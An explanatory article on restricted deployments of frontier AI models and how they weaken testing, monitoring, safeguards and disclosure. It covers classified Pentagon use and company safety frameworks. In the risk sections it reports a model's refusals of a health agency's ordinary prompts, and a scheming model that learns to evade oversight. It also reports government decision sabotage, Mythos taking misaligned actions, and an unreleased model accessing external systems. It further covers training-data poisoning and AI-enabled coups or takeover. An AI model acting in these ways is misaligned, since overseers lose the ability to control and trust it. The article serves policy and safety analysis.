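# Early-access, enterprise and classified government deployments of frontier AI models

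## What early-access, enterprise and classified deployment mean

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI offer most of their AI models to anyone who opens an account. They also have restricted deployments, in which they supply some models, or special versions of them, only to chosen testers, large companies and government agencies. Restricted deployment matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best-known American families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models (which run ChatGPT), Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

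Developers test these models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards and watch for misuse. Much of that work assumes that the developer runs the model on computers it controls and can see what users ask. That may not be true in a restricted deployment, depending on who hosts the model and what the contract allows.

### Three kinds of access

In an early-access deployment, selected testers or partners get a model, usually before a wider release. One example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several US agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model. Those details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon (the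 US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War).

In an enterprise deployment, a large organisation uses a model under its own contract. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*, reported that in October 2026 Google's cloud business began offering OpenAI's models to companies in a private preview, with a promise that business data would not be used to train the models. The public could already use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT, so enterprise access is often restricted only in a loose sense. It differs from public access in its contract, which settles who hosts the model, what happens to the customer's data, and sometimes which protections stay on.

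Classified deployment means running a model on government networks that hold secret information and that only people with a security clearance may access. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced custom models that only people who work in classified environments can use.

Some government deployments are enterprise deployments rather than classified ones. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that agencies gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, a business product with a federal security authorisation. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, built for some three million military members, civilian staff and contractors, offers commercial models for unclassified work. The version of a model also affects what an agency can do with it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease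 Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix the problem.

Early-access, enterprise and classified deployment don't include a developer's use of its own models. Staff and automated agents may run a model inside the company for months before any customer sees it. The developer can record everything the model does there, though outsiders may not know that the model exists. With public release, by contrast, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model, so academics, journalists and rival companies can probe it and publish what they find, however little the developer discloses. Restricted deployment removes that check, although people outside the company still use the model for their own work.

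### The safety process in six steps

What a developer does to make a model safe falls into six steps. Each depends on something that a restricted deployment may take away.

Developers first train a model to follow human intentions more reliably and refuse some requests by adjusting its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. To do this, a developer needs the weights and the freedom to change them. Every copy of the model keeps the effects of this training, including a copy on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to the developer's own systems. But a developer can also train a different version for a particular customer, so a customer may not have the same model as everyone else. Anthropic, for example, built Claude Gov to refuse less often when users give it classified material.

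Tests of dangerous capability measure how much help a model could give with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Testers need the version that will ship or one very close to it, expert knowledge of the danger, and enough time before handover to act on the results. For some weapons the relevant knowledge is secret, so government testers can ask questions that a company's staff cannot. Results apply to the version tested, and further training for one customer or new tools can make them out of date.

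An alignment assessment checks whether a model pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer and users did not intend. The district court listed among the undisputed facts that language models can produce responses at odds with the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when a model acts as an agent with little or no supervision. A good assessment therefore has to resemble the real job, with similar tools, permissions and lengths of task. This is hard when the customer is an intelligence agency, because the developer may not know which databases or software the agency will connect to the model, and then has to guess which conditions to test.

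Safeguards are measures that limit what a deployed model will do. Refusal training changes the model's weights, but most other safeguards are separate from the weights. They include account checks and classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block dangerous inputs or outputs. These external safeguards work only if whoever operates the servers installs them and leaves them on, and account checks also require knowing who the user is. Developers also write usage policies, which are rules customers promise to follow when using a model. A developer that can't detect breaches has to trust customers to comply.

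Monitoring and response require someone who can see the prompts, the answers and the actions the model takes through its tools. That person needs permission to read this material, which in a classified setting means a clearance, and a way to respond, such as blocking a request, closing an account, changing a classifier or replacing the model. Developers can also use failures found in real use to decide what to train against and test for next. Under an enterprise contract, a developer that promises not to train on a customer's data can still watch for misuse, but one that promises not to keep the data at all may have very little to investigate.

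Publication comes last. A developer reports a model's tests and safeguards in a document called a system card, and other people can then look for gaps or try to repeat the results. Publication requires permission to disclose. The system card also has to clearly match the model in use, because readers can learn only so much from the public version's card about a custom version with different refusals and monitoring.

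### How a model reaches a classified network

The government approves the company, the computers and the model separately. The company first needs a facility clearance, which allows it to take part in classified projects. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency after 18 months of vetting. Individual employees need their own clearances.

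The government approves the computers through two accreditation systems. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for federal agencies, and the Pentagon grades cloud environments by Impact Level, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. In June 2025 Claude gained authorisation at FedRAMP High and at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive unclassified information (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026), so that approval does not cover use on secret networks. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026), and Level 7 is above it.

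AI developers rarely build such environments themselves. Many instead use cloud providers that already have federal approval, as FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* describes. For example, Anthropic and the data-analysis company Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would supply Claude to the government through Amazon Web Services.

A model can run in a cloud region set apart for government work, in data centres where only cleared staff may operate the machines, or as a copy installed on hardware belonging to an agency or its contractor. Even when a model runs in the cloud, its developer may have no access to it. Claude reached the Pentagon through cloud providers and contractors, but on the undisputed facts before the district court, Anthropic's involvement ended when it handed over the model. The company could not view the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model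 or shut it down. One monitoring tool remained and gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not intervene. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, Anthropic said it can influence how its models operate for the Pentagon only before they go into operational use.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the company reached the deal, describes a different design. OpenAI would deploy only through the cloud, run its own set of safeguards (its "safety stack") and update classifiers as needed. Engineers with clearances would help the government on site, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI keeps much of the safeguards step and some of the monitoring step that Anthropic gave up. Anthropic's account is stronger evidence, because the government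 did not rebut it in court, while OpenAI was describing plans for a future deployment.

Before a new Claude model is used operationally, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and run their own evaluations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with those of other models and humans. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback and requests. The tests are a real outside check, but the testers answer to the customer, and good performance on the customer's tasks does not show that the model is safe overall.

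Updates are slow for much the same reason. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model as a software company would patch a program. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the new model then goes through approval again. Even unclassified systems can take months to reach users. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the product on 9 February, but Pentagon staff could not use it until 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described months of security testing before the release.

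Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that replacing one model with another takes minutes, but retraining the people who had come to rely on the old one takes far longer. The Pentagon's experience fits that estimate. In March 2026 its chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Six months later Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A developer that finds a flaw in its public service can often change a classifier the same day, but on a classified network where it has no access, the flaw may stay until the agency approves a replacement.

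### What classification forbids people to disclose

US classification rests mainly on Executive Order 13526 of 2009. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much its disclosure could damage national security. A person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a work-related need to know to see it. Anyone who shares it with someone who doesn't meet those requirements can lose their clearance and face prosecution.

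When an AI model is used for classified work, its prompts and answers, its logs, the missions it supports and any test that uses classified data are usually secret. A cleared engineer who sees the model invent a fact in an intelligence report can report it up the chain, but cannot describe the case to an uncleared colleague who could retrain the model, and the developer cannot include it in a system card. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether officials have obeyed.

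The existence of a contract is often public, as are a model's general abilities and the tests that a developer ran on its own premises. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, for example, names eight suppliers for the Pentagon's Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Other gaps in the public record come from commercial confidentiality or from officials who choose not to answer. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the deputy director of the National Security Agency discussed the government's voluntary model-testing programme in August 2026 without saying which companies were taking part. The rules themselves can also be secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that a classified threshold determines which models fall under the government preview created by the June 2026 executive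 order on frontier AI.

### From 2024 to December 2026

Anthropic says it has supported the US military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer on classified networks. Its partnership with Palantir followed in November 2024, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini that December. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that Anthropic be designated a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. OpenAI reached its classified agreement the same day. Project Glasswing began in April, the eight-company agreements were public by May, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on government previews in June. A district judge ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law, and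 Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Each of these deployments raises two questions: which of the six steps still work once the customer has the model, and who besides the developer and the customer can check that they do.

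## Whether limiting access lowers or raises catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or people permanently losing control of AI systems. Developers often cite it as their reason for withholding a model from the public. Whether withholding helps depends on how the harm would come about. Someone might use the model for an attack (misuse), or the model might act against the intentions of its developer and users (misalignment). A small group might use it to take power, or a military might depend on it for work it can't do reliably. Limiting access helps most against misuse, but it does less about the other dangers and can make some of them worse.

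### Fewer users, and time for defenders to prepare

The case against wide release rests partly on the number of users. In any large population a few people will want to do harm, and some of them will get past the safeguards. A developer that serves fifty vetted organisations has far fewer such people to stop than one that serves the public, and it knows whom to investigate when it sees suspicious use.

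Another argument for limiting access, specific to cybersecurity, is that defenders who get a model first can repair flaws before attackers have the same tool to find them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. The model had found thousands of software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026). Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. General improvements in coding and reasoning made it better at both repairing and exploiting flaws, as Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* explains.

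The head start helps only if the chosen partners maintain the software that has the flaws and their customers install the repairs before other developers catch up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, raised the possibility that the real risks already existed. If publicly available models already find many of the same flaws, holding back the best one gives partners less of a head start. The choice of partners also limits the benefit. Leicht writes in *Cut Off* that cybersecurity start-ups and allied governments looked for themselves on Anthropic's list and found only a selection of US corporations. A hospital in an allied country still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but the head start doesn't help with specialist software that no partner maintains.

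The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* goes further and argues that Washington and the industry put resources into restricting access while underfunding the defences that would protect society in the long run. Restriction and defence don't have to compete, since Project Glasswing is itself an effort to strengthen defences, though a narrow one. Restriction can also fail, as it did when unauthorised people got into Mythos Preview. An intruder then has a tool that most of the world has had no chance to prepare for.

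### Why a model's privileges matter more than its number of users

The number of users is a poor guide to the risk from a misaligned model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, reasons that for harm to occur, a model must attempt a harmful action and succeed. The damage then depends on the model's privileges, meaning the files, accounts and machines it can reach or change. A single misaligned agent that can change an electricity company's control software could do much more damage than a misaligned model that answers recipe requests from a million people.

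Customers in restricted releases often have such systems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Model access for third parties* quoted Anthropic's June 2026 estimate that, for most Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had chosen organisations for their critical infrastructure, not for the quality of their security. A misbehaving model could therefore do the most harm at the partners most worth defending.

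In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) develop the argument for models that developers use internally. They expect developers to face pressure to weaken safeguards, because safeguards often make a model less useful. They also expect companies to give internal models wider permissions, for example to read confidential research, write code and run it without a person's approval. Companies have less commercial reason to make a product safe when no outside customer will see it.

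Their main worry is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They imagine a model given the broad task of improving AI research. Ethics reviews and disagreements among staff slow it down. Each time it quietly works around an obstacle, its results improve and training rewards it, until evading oversight becomes a habit. Meanwhile, the developers are pleased with the results and give it more computing power and freedom.

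How far this applies to restricted deployment is debatable. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as use by the developer alone, yet their examples of groups that might have privileged access include government partners and early-access testers. Such customers may also get weaker safeguards and give a model wide permissions. But they usually can't retrain it, so the part of the scenario in which training rewards evasion is less applicable to them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is no public evidence about the permissions internal models have.

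In its February 2026 risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that, setting aside use at frontier AI developers, governments represented "a large majority of the remaining risk". Its main concern was what it called decision sabotage, in which a model shapes the information that reaches officials to influence what a government does. Anthropic found this unlikely, chiefly because it had seen no consistent hidden goals in the model and because such sabotage would take many actions across many conversations. It considered monitoring only a weak protection because it could see much less of what happened at third parties than inside the company.

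The April assessment of Mythos Preview did not cover external use because the model was not generally available. This omission is reasonable if partners only use the model to search code for flaws and have people check the results. It is harder to defend if they let the model change live systems, especially since Anthropic had seen it take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

### What fewer sessions do to the chance of noticing a fault

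Limiting access also affects how soon anyone learns that a model has a fault. Suppose a model fails seriously once in every 100,000 sessions. If p is the chance of failure in one session and n is the number of sessions, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If users report only one failure in ten, the chance of a reported failure is one in a million per session.

| Sessions | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of at least one report |
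|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 63% |

*Illustrative figures, calculated from the assumptions above.*

An early-access programme of 10,000 sessions would probably end without a single failure, and the developer might mistake that for evidence of safety. Even after a million sessions, the chance that nobody has reported a failure is more than one in three.

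The same figures also support limiting access. A million sessions produce ten failures on average, while 10,000 produce 0.1. Fewer sessions are better if a single failure could be catastrophic, but if most failures are minor, it is better to find them in ordinary conversations before the model is used in a power station. A small group of testers can also make up for its size by reporting every failure. In that case, 100,000 sessions give a 63% chance of a report, the same as a million sessions at the public's reporting rate. This is the best argument for finding faults in early access, provided that the testers do the kind of work later users will do and are free to report what they see.

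The formula assumes that every session carries the same risk and that a failure in one session doesn't change the chance of failure in another. Real failures may come in bursts, for instance when one customer repeatedly runs the same faulty instruction. If failures come ten at a time, a million sessions contain one burst on average, and the chance of seeing any failure drops from over 99.9% to about 63%. Reports can cluster as well. A news story may prompt thousands of users to look for a fault, and a secrecy rule can stop everyone on a network from reporting one.

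Risk also varies with what people ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce a bad answer. If military targeting data triggers a fault, public use might never reveal it, however many sessions there are, but officers on a classified network could encounter it every week.

Forecasting from small tests can partly substitute for large numbers of users. Researchers put each test query to a model many times, measure how often it produces a harmful behaviour, and use the worst queries to estimate the risk at a larger scale. In one set of tests of whether models would give out dangerous information, they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. But the method assumes that test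 queries resemble real ones, and a developer that can't see an agency's prompts has no good way to check that.

Public use of earlier models gave Anthropic some reassurance about Mythos Preview. It reasoned that heavy use would have produced warning signs if those models had been pursuing dangerous hidden goals. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors. If the strongest models go only to restricted customers, developers will have less of this evidence when they assess the next ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the view on its blog that current assessments aren't critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That may be right for Mythos, but the argument doesn't extend to more capable successors.

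Public use informs developers and puts pressure on them. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often make improvements when problems become visible, but internal use generates no such signals. Restricted access falls in between, since customers can complain to the developer even if they can't complain in public.

### Secret capability and the concentration of power

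Vetting keeps criminals out, but it doesn't protect anyone from the people who control access. Stix and colleagues describe how a company could gain a large lead without outsiders noticing. They start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, so that the same result takes a third of the computing power a year later. If AI researchers raised this to ninefold, an ordinary year's progress would take six months. That would double the pace of progress, not triple it as the paper says, because nine is three squared. Tripling the pace would take a 27-fold improvement each year and shorten an ordinary year's progress to four months. Because these gains come from software, outsiders who watch for new data centres and chip purchases could miss them.

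In one scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually begin to use it for their own ends. Ordinary corporate abuse needs employees to carry it out, and it leaves records. A capable model could do the work of many of those employees.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a similar argument about seizing a state. Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replace those people would remove this check. The paper warns about exclusive access to the most capable systems and about systems that are openly or secretly loyal to a particular leader.

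Some readers asked how such a coup would affect the risk of an AI takeover. One suggestion was that a human takeover would reduce the chances of an AI takeover and of no takeover equally. A commenter on the report disagreed, arguing that concentrated power and loss of control make each other more likely. The commenter reasoned that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power and couldn't easily have people supervise it, so the attempt could give a misaligned model a chance to take power itself.

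These arguments concern incentives and opportunities, and nobody has shown that such a plot exists. Insiders do sometimes have more capable models than customers, however. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi's summary of the company's August 2026 assessment, describes a model that Anthropic kept for internal use and that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The difference was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic disclosed it. This modest, disclosed lead is very different from the secret, rapidly growing one that the coup scenarios require.

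Companies could let more people know what a model can do without releasing it to everyone. *Model access for third parties* calls for outside safety researchers and auditors to have models as capable as those that company staff use, and one reply favoured denying the public access but granting it to safety organisations. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies give selected government agencies details of a model's capabilities and safeguards before using it internally. However, telling the government is a weak check if the people who might abuse the model run the government. Legislators, courts or other independent bodies would then need to know as well.

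### National security and reliance on commercial models

Governments have good reasons to want early access. They defend networks that hostile states attack, and can draw on classified knowledge when they test for weapons risks. A few weeks' notice of what a model can do gives them time to repair systems and plan for emergencies. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI called for the companies to forecast risks from upcoming models so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise". The Intercept published these terms in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), after a lawsuit to obtain the documents. Another argument for early access is that a country that adopts AI slowly may fall behind China.

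These reasons support letting officials test a model and prepare for it, but relying on it in military operations needs a further argument, because a model worth studying may not be safe to depend on. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has made the most sustained case against such reliance.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack military systems. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web data, where an attacker can plant examples that later change a model's behaviour. An attacker can also practise on the public version of a model and then try the same attacks on the military version. Military safety rules normally require traceability, a record of where every component came from, and no developer can supply one for web-scale data and the many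 people who label it. The paper concludes that militaries may need models kept separate from commercial ones, but acknowledges that separate models would still make mistakes and could still leak their training data.

The paper demonstrates weaknesses in this kind of model but does not document a successful attack on a military deployment. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had seen no successful case of an adversary planting hidden behaviour in this way and thought such a case unlikely, though its limited view of government use made realistic testing harder. Keeping a military version secret would do little about this weakness, because it comes from training data that the public and military versions share.

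*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that, because there is no agreed limit on acceptable risk from AI, companies with products to sell use talk of an arms race with China to justify accepting more risk. In the nuclear industry, by comparison, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. The paper also argues that unreliable AI systems could leave the United States weaker against China. It is persuasive about who should set the limit, but it doesn't settle how fast a military should move. Delay is also risky if an adversary's systems work, though Khlaaf and West doubt that AI brings the military advantage its supporters promise.

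The pace of adoption gives their argument some support. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*) that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the Pentagon's four contracts allowed, and that the department had recently halved its operational testing office. In 2026 she told The Intercept that relying on companies to forecast the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest, and called for independent assessment. Her objection favors government testers who can examine a model themselves over arrangements in which officials mostly listen to company briefings.

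Anthropic said in February that its risk assessment might no longer hold if there were credible evidence that a major government was relying on an AI model in a way that let the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The Journal's report does not establish how much influence the models had. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

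## What company safety frameworks require for models that are not public

A developer's own rules largely determine how closely it examines a model before giving it to a partner or a government agency. The developer publishes these rules in a safety framework, which sets out the tests and protections a model needs at each level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have frameworks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's came under particular strain in 2026, when each company announced a powerful model that the public could not yet use.

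For a restricted model, the most important detail in a safety framework is the event that triggers each duty. A promise to add safeguards before general release does not cover a model that only partners will ever receive, but a promise to add them once a model reaches a certain capability in training applies regardless of who the customers are.

### What triggers each company's duties

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its requirements mainly on a model's capability and sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability could create new ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it, so the rule would cover a model meant for a single intelligence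 agency.

For High models, a lot depends on how much protection is enough. Vetting customers protects against misuse, so OpenAI could reasonably accept weaker classifiers for fifty known companies than for the public. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership has the final say. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, praised the company for including misalignment during internal use. It objected that OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that the safeguards work, and said that without this the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

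Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI could argue either way about whether a restricted release counts, such as Anthropic giving a model to fifty partners. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now handle some risks, including political manipulation, through its terms of service and by monitoring models after release. This does little on a classified network where OpenAI can't see the prompts.

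The early trigger proved useful in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. A framework that applied only at release would have required nothing at that point. But the rules did not prevent problems during development. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI responded by tightening network access and permissions, pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run (a form of training by trial and error) and preparing another version of the framework.

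Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, mainly requires the company to publish information about risks. Anthropic commits to a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. The report includes an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this test. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model significantly adds to either of those two risks.

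| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (*Preparedness Framework*) |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Public deployment, or a decision that an internal model adds significant risk | High capability before deployment, Critical capability during development |
| What the company must then do | Publish an analysis of the risks | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks |
| Is there a cyber threshold? | No | Yes |
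| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

Anthropic does not define "publicly deployed", and its publication rules have no category for models that only partners or governments use. If partner access does not count as public deployment, the rule for internal models applies to such a model, assuming that Anthropic's staff also use it. But that rule does not cover chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could therefore give its partners a model that was far better at biology than any before it without having to publish an analysis of the biological weapons risk. It would still have to maintain its protections against weapons misuse, and it could choose to publish an analysis anyway.

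Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. This is the closest Anthropic comes to a rule about partners, but the policy contains so little about partner access that only a quite unusual contract would conflict with it.

Company safety frameworks neither exempt government versions of models nor set separate rules for them. Anthropic mentions government use mainly to note that its threshold for misalignment in high-stakes settings may eventually apply there. Even so, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, included a short alignment assessment of the Claude Gov model then in use. Anthropic had not published alignment results for that model before. It removed some of the material, citing intellectual property.

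Restricted deployments give Anthropic further grounds for redacting its reports, because it may remove material to comply with national security restrictions or contracts. Since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. Outside review is mandatory only if the redactions prevent readers from judging Anthropic's conclusions and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up AI research. A heavily redacted report on a government customer's model might not meet the second condition. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases.

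### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The same day, Anthropic published its first risk report under the policy, and staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. That version of the policy required the report to cover public models, plus internal ones that Anthropic determined could pose significant risks "above and beyond" those of its public models. Anthropic wrote in the report that it had considered all its models, including those it ran only internally, and named Opus 4.6 as its most capable.

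Some forum readers asked whether Mythos Preview should have been in the report too. Anthropic had reason to think the model was unusual. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs during training worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, which it had never done before. But the duty depended on Anthropic's own determination, and the company may not have understood the model's risks on the first day. One reader pointed out that if Anthropic had wanted to keep the model out of the report, it could have waited a day to deploy it. The omission is defensible under the wording of the policy, but anyone who read the report that week would have assumed that Anthropic's staff had nothing stronger than Opus 4.6.

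Anthropic later changed the rule in a way that would settle this question in its favour. Since July, each risk report has described the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The next report, published on 14 August, used the full 30 days, with a coverage date of 15 July. If staff first use a model on the day a report is published, Anthropic can now leave it out of that report and analyse it separately later.

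A longer dispute concerned that separate analysis, which Anthropic published for Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes the case against the company. The policy allowed 30 days from the date Anthropic decided that the model added significant risk, but set no deadline for making that decision. A decision on the first day of internal use would have made the analysis due in late March, but publication on 7 April was on time if the decision came on 8 March or later.

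It was also unclear whether Mythos Preview met the test. Anthropic rated the model's misalignment risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could mean a significant increase or a trivial one. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which answered that Mythos Preview should probably have counted, but the author was less sure and thought the rule was too ambiguous to tell.

The author considered the argument about partner access stronger. Many Project Glasswing partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April. If giving them access was a public deployment, Anthropic had to provide the analysis as soon as the partners had the model. The best evidence for this view is in the system card, where Anthropic explained the analysis by citing its rule for public deployments. But it paraphrased the rule, writing "release" where the policy uses "publicly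 deploy". The author argued that if the limited release in April triggered the rule, the earlier access should have too, because there was no principled difference between the launch partners and the 40 or so organisations that joined them.

One commenter replied that a deployment is public when a member of the public can use the model, and that this was never true of Mythos Preview. The paragraph in the system card might have been left over from an earlier card, or from a draft from when Anthropic still planned a general release. Other commenters objected that, on this reading, the policy would not cover partner access. One had lost patience with what they saw as Anthropic's pattern of implying a commitment and then retreating to a narrower reading when challenged.

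The commenter who defended Anthropic has the better argument about the wording, since few people would call a model public when only about fifty chosen organisations can use it. But on this reading, the rules have a gap that is more serious than one late document, because it affects every partner-only model until someone closes it. Anthropic has revised the publication rules several times since February, but version 3.4 still does not define public deployment.

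### What replaced the commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a much stronger promise. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

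From October 2024, the older policy required models that needed Anthropic's enhanced protections to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, before general access. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, it instead required a combination of access controls and monitoring. In its 2024 plans for these protections, Anthropic (2026) described judging potential partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. Careful vetting would compensate for looser safeguards.

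Version 3.0 removed the unilateral promise. Anthropic reasoned that total risk depends on every developer, so if careful companies stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would be unable to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone, and a separate list of its own plans. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to strengthen what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

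The blogger Zvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He saw flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Anthropic could always amend the old policy, but an amendment forces a company to abandon a promise in public, and a flexible policy makes that less necessary.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second case, Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

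A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if automated research plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and progress looks likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was not highly capable in this sense, so neither commitment applied to it.

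To trigger either commitment, Anthropic needs good evidence about the models its competitors have or will soon have, including models that only the competitors' own staff, partners or government customers can use. Such evidence will be rarer if developers keep more of their best models out of public view.

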